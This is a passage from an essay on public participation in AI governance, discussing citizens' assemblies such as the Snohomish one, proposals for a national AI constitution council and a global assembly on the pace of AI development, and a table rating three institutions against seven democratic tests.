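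A company can partly answer this by committing to L2 or L3 for certain rules, and by describing a survey as research when it is only research. But its next board could withdraw the commitment unless a contract or law prevented it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues, more pessimistically, that democratic states already fail to hold economic power to account and will fail with AI too. This goes too far, since elected governments have taken lead out of petrol and forced carmakers to recall dangerous vehicles. The argument works better as a case against relying on voluntary consultation.

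Another worry is that majorities may be uninformed or open to manipulation. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how strongly a majority's accuracy depends on the accuracy of individual voters. Suppose 29 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 86% of the time. If misleading information lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 14% of the time, and a larger group would do even worse.

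*The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that residents should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and can leave technical parameters to experts working within those limits. This division is sensible, but the boundary is not always clear. In Snohomish, one group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%. Deciding how many errors to tolerate is a value judgement, but it depends on what counts as an error and on the consequences. A 5% error rate might be acceptable for translated newsletters but probably not for emergency calls.

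Leaving everything to experts also has drawbacks. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Bertsou and colleagues comparing decisions led by human experts with decisions based on AI. Both are meant to produce efficient, evidence-based results, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question.

Whoever chooses the experts can also influence an assembly. The speakers in Snohomish included the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that later supported and helped to write *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, a favourable article about the process. This does not show that he misled anyone, but it is a reason for organisers to publish how they chose the speakers and let members invite others. *The urban right to AI* also recommends training for participants and explicit rules to prevent capture by special interests.

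Participation also takes money and time. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay to consult people about physical infrastructure, and that spending on AI should rise with the risk. The $500 payments in Snohomish would have totalled at most $20,000 for 40 people, although the organisers also had to pay for facilitators and recruitment. Five foundations supported the project, and a city that wanted to hold assemblies regularly would need more permanent funding.

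The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a more basic objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"*. He opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in governing AI, partly because they neglect existing democratic institutions. A legislature has a mandate from millions of voters and can weigh AI against schools, hospitals and taxes, whereas 29 residents who answered a letter do not legally represent anyone.

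This objection is a strong reason not to let an assembly replace a legislature, but it doesn't rule out one that advises a legislature or acts under powers the legislature has given it. The Snohomish council chose to hold the assembly and can reject its advice, so it keeps its authority. The objection is also weaker where legislators have the right to decide but have not used it. If no law governs how a chatbot should handle political persuasion, its developer decides. Public participation may then be an improvement, even if legislation would be better.

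There may be no legislature with the right to set the objective of a system used around the world. People in different countries do not vote together, and many live under governments they cannot remove. Decisions can be kept as local as their effects, with Snohomish residents setting rules for Snohomish's services, but this does not work for rules built into a single model used everywhere, or for risks that cross borders.

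### Proposals for bodies with more authority

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, a national body that would choose the constitutions of AI models. Its 100 members would be randomly selected, representative of the United States, and would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

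This would give the public more influence than a survey does, because the decision would have financial consequences. It comes close to L4 in the Democracy Levels framework, since each Council would follow the last without anyone having to decide whether to consult the public. Later Councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. Frazier also expects the effects to spread, because companies and other users may prefer models that meet the government's standard.

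The Council's power would depend heavily on the submissions and briefing it received, because members would not write constitutions themselves. AI companies would probably submit many of the best-prepared candidates. If the three winners resembled the companies' existing documents, each company could adopt the closest one and change very little. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the submissions and probably help to prepare the briefing, so it could also influence the choice. The proposal also needs firmer protection for minorities, since a majority of the Council could choose three documents that all neglected the same group.

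Frazier presents this as a sketch and expects problems in the details. One improvement would be to let the Council commission a constitution if it disliked all the candidates. A law could also define when the government may suspend the Council's choice, so that a new administration could not simply ignore that choice.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of national governments and the leading AI companies. It would consider the pace of AI development, not the objective of a particular system. They compare the race between developers to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each person will stop cooperating if they expect someone else to.

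For example, suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each developer, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. A developer should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all the others will too. If there are ten others and each independently has a 97% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten will is about 74%. The developer would therefore race, even though it trusts each of the others and would prefer everyone to slow down.

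Landemore and Tang conclude that developers and governments need assurance more than coercion. That requires a way to verify what each developer is doing and a witness all sides believe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival government when the companies engage them and define the risk limits they use. They think a global assembly could be a more credible witness.

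The argument is a reason to value independence, but the assembly would still rely on technical evaluators for its facts. Its membership could also be controversial. A random draw of 1,000 people from the world's population would include roughly 350 from India and China and about 40 from the United States. This treats people equally, but the US government might not see such an assembly as the right body to judge American companies. Giving powerful countries more seats might make them more willing to cooperate, but it would reduce the equality that gives the assembly its moral authority. Without a treaty, the assembly's decisions would have moral weight but no legal force.

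The Citizens' Track on AI campaign has the more modest aim of including community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Global Citizens' Assembly and the AI & Democracy Foundation. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Local assemblies could raise problems that diplomats miss, but unless governments agree to respond, the campaign would bring more people into the discussion without changing who decides.

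### Applying the tests

The table applies the seven tests to the US lung allocation score, OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec and the Snohomish assembly. The marks are for how each institution made its decisions, not for whether the results were correct.

| Test | Lung allocation score | OpenAI's survey | Snohomish assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Partly: the public could take part, but those who did were volunteers | Partly: participants came from 19 countries, but all had to read English | Yes: organisers used random invitations and a representative selection, though 11 of the 40 missed the final stage |
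| Published reasons and weights | Yes: anyone can see the formulas and recalculate a score | Partly: OpenAI explained its decisions, but people may find the automated steps hard to follow | Partly: the report separates proposals by level of support, but the council's reasons are a separate matter |
| Real influence | Partly: the final weights differ widely from the results of the public exercise and the committee's own | Partly: OpenAI clarified a rule, but refused or deferred larger changes | Partly: the council formally received the advice, but it chooses what to adopt |
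| Protection of minorities and rights | Partly: simulations checked vulnerable groups, but patients with type O blood remained at a disadvantage | Partly: OpenAI kept its ban on targeted political persuasion, but the survey concentrated on shared preferences | Partly: six of the 29 members could block a proposal, including one that protected a minority |
| Appeal | Partly: hospitals can request exceptions, but skipped patients have no published reason to contest | No: OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to participants | Partly: members recommended appeals for residents harmed by an algorithm, but the council would have to create them |
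| Revision | Yes: the network corrected the blood-type scale, and the emergency weights have an expiry date | Partly: OpenAI revises the Spec, but decides when and how | Partly: members recommended a permanent oversight board, but their own work ended after three weekends |
| Power to overrule | Partly: the Board has formal authority, but it used emergency powers before consulting the public | No: OpenAI alone decides which proposals to accept | Yes: the elected council has the final say, and voters can replace its members |
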